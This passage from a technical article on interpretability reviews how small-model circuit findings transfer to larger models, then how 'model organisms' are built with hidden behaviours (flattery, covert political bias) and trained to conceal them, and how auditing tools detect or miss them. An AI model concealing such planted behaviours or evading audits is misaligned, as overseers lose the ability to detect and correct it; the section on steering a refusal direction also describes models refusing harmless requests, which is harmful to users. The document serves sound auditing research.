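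Extra depth gives a network more ways to do the same task. A network with one layer and two attention heads, trained on a symbolic version of the "Mary" task, solves it perfectly. The circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, takes several steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice, later heads use this to direct attention away from John, and the name-movers then copy Mary. An accurate explanation of the one-layer network would be a poor guide to GPT-2, even though both give the right answer.

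Researchers also tend to choose simple tasks. Beginners are commonly advised to pick a slightly algorithmic behaviour with a one-word answer, and to compare two prompts that differ as little as possible. This is sensible advice for finding a circuit, but if researchers mostly look where they expect a simple circuit, and then check for that same circuit in larger models, their findings will probably hold more often than they would for behaviours in general. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

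### Circuits that persist across training and scale

On those simple tasks, there is good evidence that findings in small networks hold in larger ones. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. They studied four tasks: the "Mary" task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

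They examined the algorithm itself only for the "Mary" task. After working out the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, they calculated how much each step depended on the heads they had identified. For example, for the step in which name-movers attend to the right name, they divided the effect of disrupting the identified heads by the effect of disrupting every head that could influence the name-movers.

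These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. They stayed fairly stable through the rest of training and were also high in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed function, as described above, but the steps stayed the same. Studying only the small model would have given a researcher a mostly correct outline of the larger ones.

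The details were less consistent. All but the smallest of these circuits had heads for detecting duplicate names. Copy-suppression heads lowered the score of the wrong name in Pythia but the right name in GPT-2 Small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

All these models belong to one family, with the same training data and a shared design, so they are more alike than two models from different companies. On the "Mary" task, the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, with learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues lacked the resources to search for circuits in those two, so it is unclear whether they learned the same algorithm slowly or a different one.

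### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested a wider range of models but simpler findings. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, for 110 ordered pairs of models. Their main example was a refusal direction, which they found by averaging a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracting the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

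Two models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one can't always be added directly to the other. Armstrong and colleagues ran both models on the same 5,400 ordinary questions and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They passed the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model, and measured what share of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction it reproduced.

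On average, the carried direction recovered 54% of the effect. When the researchers added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data for the map, recovery rose to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the recovery did not come from a general disturbance to the model. Model size made little difference. With the extra prompts included, a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

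They also carried over a direction that scores possible answers to multiple-choice questions. With the general map, the direction recovered 16% of the accuracy gain on ARC, a set of science questions, and 77% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. After they added prompts from each task, these figures rose to 88% and 98%. A probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative also became as accurate as the second model's own probe.

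The limit was what the map's data covered. The general data already included 600 ARC questions, but without any candidate answers, and the direction acts on a question followed by an answer. A map built only from grade-school maths problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect. Armstrong and colleagues express coverage as a score *c* between 0 and 1, which measures how much of a direction lies where the map's data vary. They prove that, if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant inputs, the angle *θ* between the carried direction and the second model's own satisfies, on average over noise,

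sin *θ* ≤ *κ*√(1 − *c*²).

*κ* depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. The general map's coverage for refusal was 0.88, so even when *κ* is 1, the error could be as large as about 28 degrees. Adding the task prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and lowered that limit to about 6 degrees. In the experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the refusal effect on average, and runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. The maps failed on unfamiliar inputs for much the same reason as the simplified copies in the paper by Friedman and colleagues.

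This is strong evidence that some directions correspond across a wide range of model sizes. But Armstrong and colleagues left out models whose own direction did not work, so the evidence applies only where there is an effect to recover. For example, they excluded one 7-billion-parameter model as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. The results therefore don't show how often a direction found in one model will exist in another.

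Even the smallest model has a billion parameters, so this study, too, is about language models of different sizes rather than toy networks. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or SAE features, which may need a different kind of map. The method also requires access to the larger model's activations. With that access and the same 32 prompts, a researcher could build a refusal direction directly in the larger model and recover 97% of the effect, so carrying the direction over is useful mainly as evidence that the two models work alike. For the multiple-choice direction, it also saves labelling, because the right answers are harder to identify from the larger model's unlabelled activations.

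### Five ways a finding can generalise

Evidence like this is hard to summarise as a simple yes or no. Trott proposes asking separately about five kinds of correspondence between two models:

| Kind of correspondence | What has to match | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What a component does | Heads that copy the right name appear in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
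| Developmental | When it appears in training | Most Pythia models develop induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Which layer it is in | A refusal direction works halfway through most models, but only three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-72B |
| Relational | Which components it works with | The steps for finding the right name recur, though some models use extra kinds of head |
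| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | Refusal directions correspond after a linear map |

Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. The others make the claim more precise and can strengthen it. In Trott's data, previous-token attention grew along almost the same curve in different seeds of one model size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between sizes the correlation was 0.95, and larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly. These measurements cover only which tokens the heads attend to, and Trott did not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions.

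Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to generalise are those that deal with the units a model processes, such as tokens, and clearly help it predict the next token. Induction heads fit both criteria. A circuit for a concept that humans find natural but that rarely helps with prediction would be a weaker candidate, even if it looked just as clean in a small network.

### Success rates from pretraining research

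Companies that train language models also depend on small experiments to choose between sets of training data, because they can't afford to train a large model on each. Research on this problem concerns benchmark scores rather than mechanisms, so it isn't interpretability research, but it does measure how often small experiments identify the better data for a large model.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they tested whether the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over the seeds. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each of these small models needed roughly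 2% of the computing used for a 1-billion-parameter model. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computing.

How well small experiments predicted the results of large ones varied widely between benchmarks. Tiny experiments could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less computing than the full models needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large models. The predictions also depended on what the researchers measured in the small models. A small model may get a question wrong but still give the right answer a higher probability than another small model does. When Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities instead of the number of correct answers, they could predict more than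 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the computing the full models needed.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to explain why some benchmarks predict better. They defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores near the end of training / its average score

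Suppose small models trained on different data score between 40 and 50, and one model's score varies by about 0.5 between its last few checkpoints. If the average score across models equals the average across those checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 0.5 = 20. If the models' scores range only from 44 to 46, the ratio is 4, and their ranking could easily change by chance.

Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked the data correctly. Neither signal nor noise correlated much on its own. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had little noise, but the models' scores were too close together. Scores on the harder version of ARC were further apart but noisier. Averaging scores from several checkpoints reduced the noise and made the predictions more accurate.

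The 80% figure is not an estimate of how likely a circuit is to carry over, because two models can agree about which training data are better while computing their answers in different ways. The work on signal and noise is easier to apply. If one interpretability method beats another by a small margin in small models, and the margin varies a lot from run to run, there is little reason to expect the same method to win in a large model.

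### The case for toy networks

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the modular-addition study, has argued for studying toy language models, which have only one to four layers but, unlike the arithmetic networks, are trained on ordinary text and code. Their inputs and outputs are readable, and having so few layers limits how complex the computation between them can become. He thinks this work will help research on larger models because some circuits will recur there, as induction heads did, and because researchers will learn better ways to reverse-engineer networks. He is less certain of the second benefit, because some techniques that work well in toy models have worked less well in larger ones.

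Nanda guesses that enough carries over from small networks to justify a significant amount of work on them, provided that researchers also test their findings in larger models. He considers it a serious mistake to build an elegant theory from toy networks and never check it in the language models that prompted the question. That seems right, given the evidence above. Researchers correctly predicted from the two-layer network that larger models would have induction heads, but only experiments on those models could show what else helped them learn from examples.

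A toy network can also be a better choice than a large model studied on a few similar prompts, even though the large model looks more realistic. An explanation based on those prompts may fail on other inputs, where overlapping features that were inactive may become active. An explanation of a toy network is at least likely to be true of that network, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a complete account of a language model.

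Toy networks also allow proofs. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified network on a minimal version of in-context learning. They proved that training can change its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the formation of an induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input's length. Because the network was modified, this may not hold for ordinary language models, but it gives researchers a specific prediction to test in them.

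Research can also move from a trained language model to a toy model, as it did with the interference weights that Olah and colleagues studied. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used an SAE to find features in a one-layer language model. They examined how strongly a feature raised or lowered each token's score and saw a few large weights that made sense and many smaller ones that did not. When they compared matching features in two separately trained models, the weights that made sense tended to agree, while the others looked unrelated.

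Olah and colleagues suspected interference in the language model but could not confirm it, because nobody knew which weights the model needed. In the toy network, they could remove each connection and see whether the error increased. The toy network reproduced both patterns seen in the language model. When they trained it again with a different seed, the useful weights were large in both versions, but the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. This makes interference a plausible explanation for what they saw in the language model, though another cause could produce similar plots.

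The match also took some tuning, since the first toy network resembled the language model more closely when the researchers stopped its training early. They then built a more complicated toy network to reproduce the overlap between useful and interfering weights, but could not find a version that kept all the properties they wanted when fully trained. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

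The toy network may be most useful for testing shortcuts. Removing connections one at a time is feasible with 100 features, but 10 million features would mean checking 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues used the toy network, where they knew which weights were useful, to compare faster ways of identifying them, such as looking at a connection's average effect on real inputs. They suggest doing the slower calculation for a small number of weights in a real model to see whether the shortcuts work there too.

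## Why models with a planted behaviour can be too easy to read

Olah and colleagues could test shortcuts in their toy network because they knew which connections it needed. Researchers have a similar advantage with model organisms, which are language models they have trained to show a particular behaviour. But the training that plants the behaviour may leave other traces, and a method may succeed by detecting those. Such a method could do well on every model organism and still fail on a target model, where a behaviour would have developed in some other way.

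### Planting a behaviour and scoring a method

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished language model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of new examples. The common methods differ in what those examples contain.

The most direct way to plant a behaviour is to train a model on transcripts of conversations in which the assistant already shows it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For the transcript version of each behaviour, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.

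Synthetic documents describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional AI system, PRISM-4. After training on these documents, the Llama model shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4. Researchers also use such documents to plant false beliefs.

A third recipe uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it reduces

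−log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A change that makes both answers more likely by the same factor cancels out. If the answers differ only in whether they recommend an Italian dish, the model gains little from a general lean towards cookery.

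To score an interpretability method, researchers give it to an investigator who hasn't been told what the planted behaviour is. In AuditBench the investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the organism, uses one additional tool, and submits ten guesses. A separate model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of organism and tool.

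Many of the models initially output a description of their planted behaviour when asked about it, which would have made the test trivial, so the team trained all of them to stop. The milder version of this training used rewritten answers that didn't disclose the behaviour, and the stricter version also penalised the original answers that disclosed it.

The investigators' success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over tools, they identified the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations when the models had been trained on documents with the milder method, but in only 22.2% when the models had been trained on transcripts with the stricter one. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not make the models show them equally often, and a behaviour that appears more often is easier to notice.

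### The training topic appears in unrelated text

The best-known evidence that model organisms are too easy to read comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had false beliefs planted with synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six were "Taboo" models of the kind described earlier, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

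Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the samples. Hardly any of the samples were about cakes, so if training on false baking advice had changed only how a model talks about cakes, the average should have had little to do with them.

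The average difference often revealed the training topic. Minder and colleagues turned it into tokens with a method related to the logit lens. This method inserts a vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. About 20% to 80% of the top twenty tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the organism and model. They also added the difference to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one cake organism began a text on a "Cake Baking Method".

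An investigator based on GPT-5 received these results and could put up to five questions to the models. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had no results but could ask up to fifty questions. The relative gap was wider for details. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of organisms with the results and 1% without them. For a false-belief organism, "cake baking" was enough to count as the broad aim, so the 91% mainly shows that the topic was easy to read.

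Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related words more likely whatever the input, and nothing in the training data discourages this. Cloud and Slocum (2025) make the general point in *narrow finetuning is different* that the objective in narrow training doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so strange side effects can go uncorrected.

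To test the explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the lean and measured what happened to the model's error. They replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value:

new activation = organism's activation + P(original activation − organism's activation)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. The change increased the error on the training documents in all three models tested, so the lean helped there. On ordinary text it reduced the error for a Qwen model and a Llama model, as the overfitting explanation predicts. For a Gemma model it raised the error slightly, but using unrelated directions raised it about as much.

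Two further results suggest that narrow training is the cause. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. And when Minder and colleagues compared organisms with versions from before chat training, so that the difference included both chat and narrow training, the investigator still found the planted topic about as well. A small amount of narrow training at the end had obscured the effects of the much broader stage before it.

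If overfitting to one topic is the problem, a more varied training set should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-belief documents and added ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples of web text weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the investigator could no longer reliably name the topic. The Llama model lost nearly all its traces with the smallest amount of added text, but it also learned the false beliefs less well. The loss was milder in the other two models. The traces may therefore have become harder to read partly because the planted behaviour was weaker, but we can't tell from this experiment how much that contributed.

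### The same behaviour from seven recipes

The Model Organism Lottery, which used cake, Italian-food and submarine quirks, addressed this problem directly. Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training so that all the models with the same quirk and base model showed it about equally often. Most ended within six percentage points of the reference model. In the OLMo models, for example, the cake quirk appeared on 30.6% of prompts with both a transcript recipe and a very different preference recipe.

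Szablewski and colleagues also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on irrelevant prompts and that an investigator couldn't guess them from ordinary output. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check. The team left document-trained submarine models out of its main results because a method could have succeeded on some of them without using their internals.

Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, reruns the preference stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk present in less than 2.5% of the pairs, which is meant to be closer to how a quirk might arise by accident. The team also made versions of all three quirks in a Gemma model.

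They tested the models with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. Steering adds the average activation difference and examines the resulting text. The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for differences in how layers store information. For the oracles and steering, an investigator who did not know the quirk had to guess it. The test for the two lenses was easier because a judge who knew the quirk marked the relevant tokens.

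The results varied widely between training recipes. In the OLMo submarine models, the logit lens gave submarine-related tokens a total probability of about 69% at the best layer after transcript training without unrelated data, but only about 3% after integrated training. Yet the second model showed the behaviour slightly more often, on 81% of relevant prompts compared with 75% for the first.

No recipe consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. For the cake quirk, document training gave the highest logit-lens readings, but these reached only about 2%, and many of the study's lens readings were no higher than noise. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma left the order of the recipes much the same for Italian food but changed it for cakes. The source of the training text also mattered, since submarine models retrained on newly generated examples were generally harder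 to read at the same behaviour strength. The most consistent pattern was that integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering.

These differences are examples of construction variance, the spread in results that comes from how a test model was built. They were much larger than the differences between seeds. When Szablewski and colleagues changed the data order for the OLMo cake models, nearly all the scores stayed about the same, so the gaps between recipes are unlikely to have come from data order. This is weaker evidence that data order never matters, because most methods read the cake quirk poorly and scores near zero have little room to vary.

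The largest general drop came when the team used the organisms as teachers and trained fresh models, called students, on their answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models that share a base can pass on traits through hidden signals in the text. With behaviour strength matched, the oracle method identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% in their students. The rate was 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers, and 5.6% for students of preference-trained teachers.

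Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves detectable traces of its own in the model. A student is trained only on the teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears among the teacher's ordinary habits. This explanation is plausible, but learning from another model's answers is not enough by itself to hide a quirk, because students of models that had only been told to show the quirk were still fairly easy to read. Some of those students also showed their quirks too widely or revealed them in ordinary output, so they are not a clean comparison.

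When the team used oracles on the Italian-food organisms without the usual comparison with an earlier version of the model, every recipe scored roughly the same. At least for that quirk, the recipe mostly affected how visible the change was, and an auditor with only the final model would have seen much less of the difference.

### Artificial training can also make models harder to read

In eight comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without unrelated data, mixing it in substantially reduced the oracle method's accuracy in two cases, substantially increased it in two, and made little difference in four. This doesn't fit well with the idea that artificial organisms are easy to read and realistic ones are hard, which the earlier results might suggest.

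This conflicts with the sharp drop that Minder and colleagues found, but several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Minder and colleagues did not hold behaviour strength constant, used different tools, and tested mixing only on false beliefs learned from documents. In the Lottery's test, about 36% of the dataset used to dilute the transcripts and preference pairs consisted of duplicates, so those models saw less variety than intended. Mixing may still help in some settings, but a researcher can't assume that a mixed organism is a harder test.

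Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) raise a stronger challenge in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They argue that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour but otherwise resemble the model it came from. They measured resemblance with a general-knowledge test, a test of chat quality, and a judge that tried to tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's. They also checked whether activations on unrelated text revealed the training topic, using much the same method as Minder and colleagues.

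Wang and colleagues applied these tests to 19 OLMo organisms from the Lottery and found that the logit lens worked better on models closer to the original. Its performance correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). In one pair of cake organisms that showed the behaviour equally often, one answered ordinary questions normally and the other began repeating itself. The logit lens found more quirk-related tokens in the normal one.

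If damage makes a model harder to read, a low score on a model organism can be as misleading as a high one. Narrow training may both leave an obvious trace that helps one tool and disrupt the representations another tool relies on. But the correlations don't establish this, because they cover three different quirks, and a quirk can affect both quantities. For example, the submarine quirk generally needed less fine-tuning than the cake quirk and gave much higher logit-lens readings.

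Wang and colleagues then built their own organisms, which gave medically biased answers depending on a patient's gender, age or race. Whether more natural organisms were easier or harder to read depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed less about gender-biased organisms with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more about race-biased organisms with better medical knowledge (0.49).

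The medical organisms are also an exception to the finding of Minder and colleagues. Although their training was narrow, the activation differences on unrelated text revealed almost nothing about it, even when no unrelated data was mixed into the training. This may be because the training included cases where the patient detail was absent and the model had to give the original answer. A constant shift towards the biased answer would have increased the error on those cases.

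### Comparing interpretability with asking the model

A method can also score well because the model's answers in conversation reveal the planted behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool finds in a model's internals from what anyone could learn by asking the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow hidden rules, such as "buy the car if it is red and was made after 2015". Each decision involved ten pieces of information, one to four of which mattered.

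Researchers trained one group of models to give true reasons for their decisions, another to give false reasons, and a third to give no reasons. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict its decisions in 90 more cases. The researchers asked the model for its reasons by supplying the start of an answer, such as "yes, because", and letting the model continue.

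The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the investigator predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
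| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false reasons or none, the gradient-based methods had a small advantage. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement over the ten decisions alone.

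A simple program that was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the hidden rules were decision trees scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, close to the gradient-based methods. Access to the model's internals therefore gave about the same advantage as knowing the general form of the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on what a tool can add. If I is the information that its output carries about the model's next decision, beyond the observed decisions and stated reasons, then

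gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

for an investigator who makes the best possible use of everything available. With I = 0.02 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed ten percentage points. If the stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on them. A benchmark whose organisms explain themselves honestly therefore cannot show what interpretability adds.

Results from the car-buying models show why the tools failed. Zhong and colleagues examined how strongly each tool's output pointed to each piece of information. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which piece of information it was, such as colour or brand, and only about another 2% depended on whether that information affected the decision. The logit lens was therefore picking up what the model had read, whether or not the model used it. For relevance patching, about 56% of the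 variation depended on whether the information affected the decision, so this tool was picking up what the model used.

These organisms are artificial too. Training them to answer with a single word damaged other abilities, and the models in the no-reasons group often couldn't explain themselves at all. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on preference pairs, which largely restored their chat quality and reasoning. The models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. The logit lens's poor results in the table may therefore be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues built the models.

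AuditBench, which used much larger models and less artificial behaviours, also found that conversation was hard to improve on. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internal information. A second model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the organism continued them. This worked especially well on organisms trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a text resembles their training.

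Tools that examine activations helped mainly with model organisms that were easy to audit. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes followed misleading tool output and asked fewer useful questions, so a tool that provides real information can still make an audit worse.

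The tools also succeeded in individual cases. One organism was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. This is good evidence that the tools can point an investigator in the right direction, but the text-continuation tool did slightly better, with 15 successes.

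### Remedies and what they cost

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. This requires more training, and in their Llama model even a small amount of unrelated data weakened the false beliefs. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, it made the organism's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, because the organism picked up the style of the added text. A researcher can partly reconcile the two recommendations by checking whether activations on unrelated text reveal the planted topic, and adding data only if they do.

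Szablewski and colleagues want benchmarks to use many recipes and match behaviour strength across them. Matching requires searching for a suitable learning rate and stopping point for every model, then judging hundreds of its answers. This rules out differences in strength as an explanation for the results, but two models that show a quirk equally often can still differ in other ways, such as how readily they reveal it in conversation.

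They also recommend including integrated training where possible. One run took about four hours on four data-centre chips, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single older chip. Integrated training also needs the original training data, which most developers don't release. Students of preference-trained teachers were at least as hard to read, used a fraction of the computing and don't need the original data. So far the evidence for them comes from models of about a billion parameters with harmless quirks. Being hard to read also doesn't make them realistic, and it would be useful to know how they score on the tests of general ability that Wang and colleagues propose.

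The cheapest remedy is to move a finished organism part of the way back towards the original model. Wang and colleagues average the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

In one age-biased organism, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as before merging, but it fell below Wang and colleagues' threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. Moving towards the original model raised medical accuracy from 82% of the original's level to as much as 97%. Merging needs no further training, though the researcher has to test several values of q. Wang and colleagues also favour starting from preference pairs rather than transcripts, because their preference-trained organisms kept more of their medical knowledge. They acknowledge that their measures only approximate realism, and that researchers could optimise the measures instead of realism.

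Zhong and colleagues used a different remedy, keeping the model organisms artificial but controlling what conversation can reveal. This allows a fair comparison between tools and questioning the model, but the hidden rules are much simpler than the behaviours auditors worry about. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on these rules is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. This is reasonable for tools meant to explain decisions, but less so for a tool such as the logit lens, which may reveal a secret word even if it fails to show how a model weighs ten facts.

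Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on organisms trained in several ways, because nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. The number of tests grows quickly as organisms and tools are added. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of 56 organisms and 13 tool configurations, or 11,648 in total, and the main results still came from a single base model.

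## Where the noise in language-model experiments comes from

Researchers can avoid the artificial traces in model organisms by studying something a language model learned in ordinary training, but then they have no planted answer to check their findings against. Repeating the analysis can also produce a different circuit from the same model, because each step has its own source of variation.

### One circuit search, step by step

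Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The model's attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between them) pass information to one another along 32,491 connections, and the researcher needs to identify which of these matter for the task.

The search starts with a sample of prompts, perhaps a few hundred with different events and years. Each prompt needs an altered version that removes the information under study. Researchers often change 1732 to 1701, which makes almost any ending later than the starting year, so 18 and 25 become correct answers. They could instead add random noise to the model's representation of the prompt, but this disturbs more than the year.

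The researcher measures one connection's effect by applying activation patching to that connection alone, replacing its value with the one from the altered prompt. If the model normally gives later years 80 percentage points more probability than earlier ones, and the patch reduces this gap to 74 points, the connection's effect on that prompt is 6 points.

Doing this for every connection on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of the model. Most researchers therefore use an approximation, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all the connections at once with three passes through the model per prompt:

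estimated effect = change in the connection's value × slope of the output

The estimate uses the gradient of the output as its slope, so it is good if the output changes along a straight line. In a language model, however, the slope may be very different a short distance away. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two prompts.

The researcher then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts, keeps the connections with the largest averages, and drops any that no longer link to the rest. With this cut-off, a small difference in score can decide whether a connection is included in the circuit. If the last connection included scores 0.050 and the next one scores 0.049, a slightly different set of prompts could reverse their order and change which one is kept.

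### How much the circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation that builds up through these steps. Exact effects take a lot of computation, so they calculated them only in GPT-2 Small, on the year task and the "Mary" task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. A connection may really matter more for some prompts than for others, so this variation isn't measurement error. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

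Averaging over prompts reduces the problem. If the prompts are independent, the uncertainty in the average, as a share of the average, is roughly

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of prompts)

With 100 prompts, a ratio of 0.5 gives an uncertainty of 5%, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 15%. Even 5% is enough to reorder connections that have nearly equal scores at the cut-off.

To see what this does to finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each dataset with EAP-IG, using GPT-2 Small, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model and its instruction-tuned version. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

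J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

If two circuits have ten connections each and share seven, they have 13 distinct connections between them, so J = 7/13 = 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of its connections that each circuit shares with the other. The average in the experiment was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size corresponds to sharing about 72% of their connections.

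Overlap was higher when the team generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). In the table, "mismatch" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Mismatch | Overlap, fresh prompts | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| "Mary" | Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
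| "Mary" | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Year | Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Year | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

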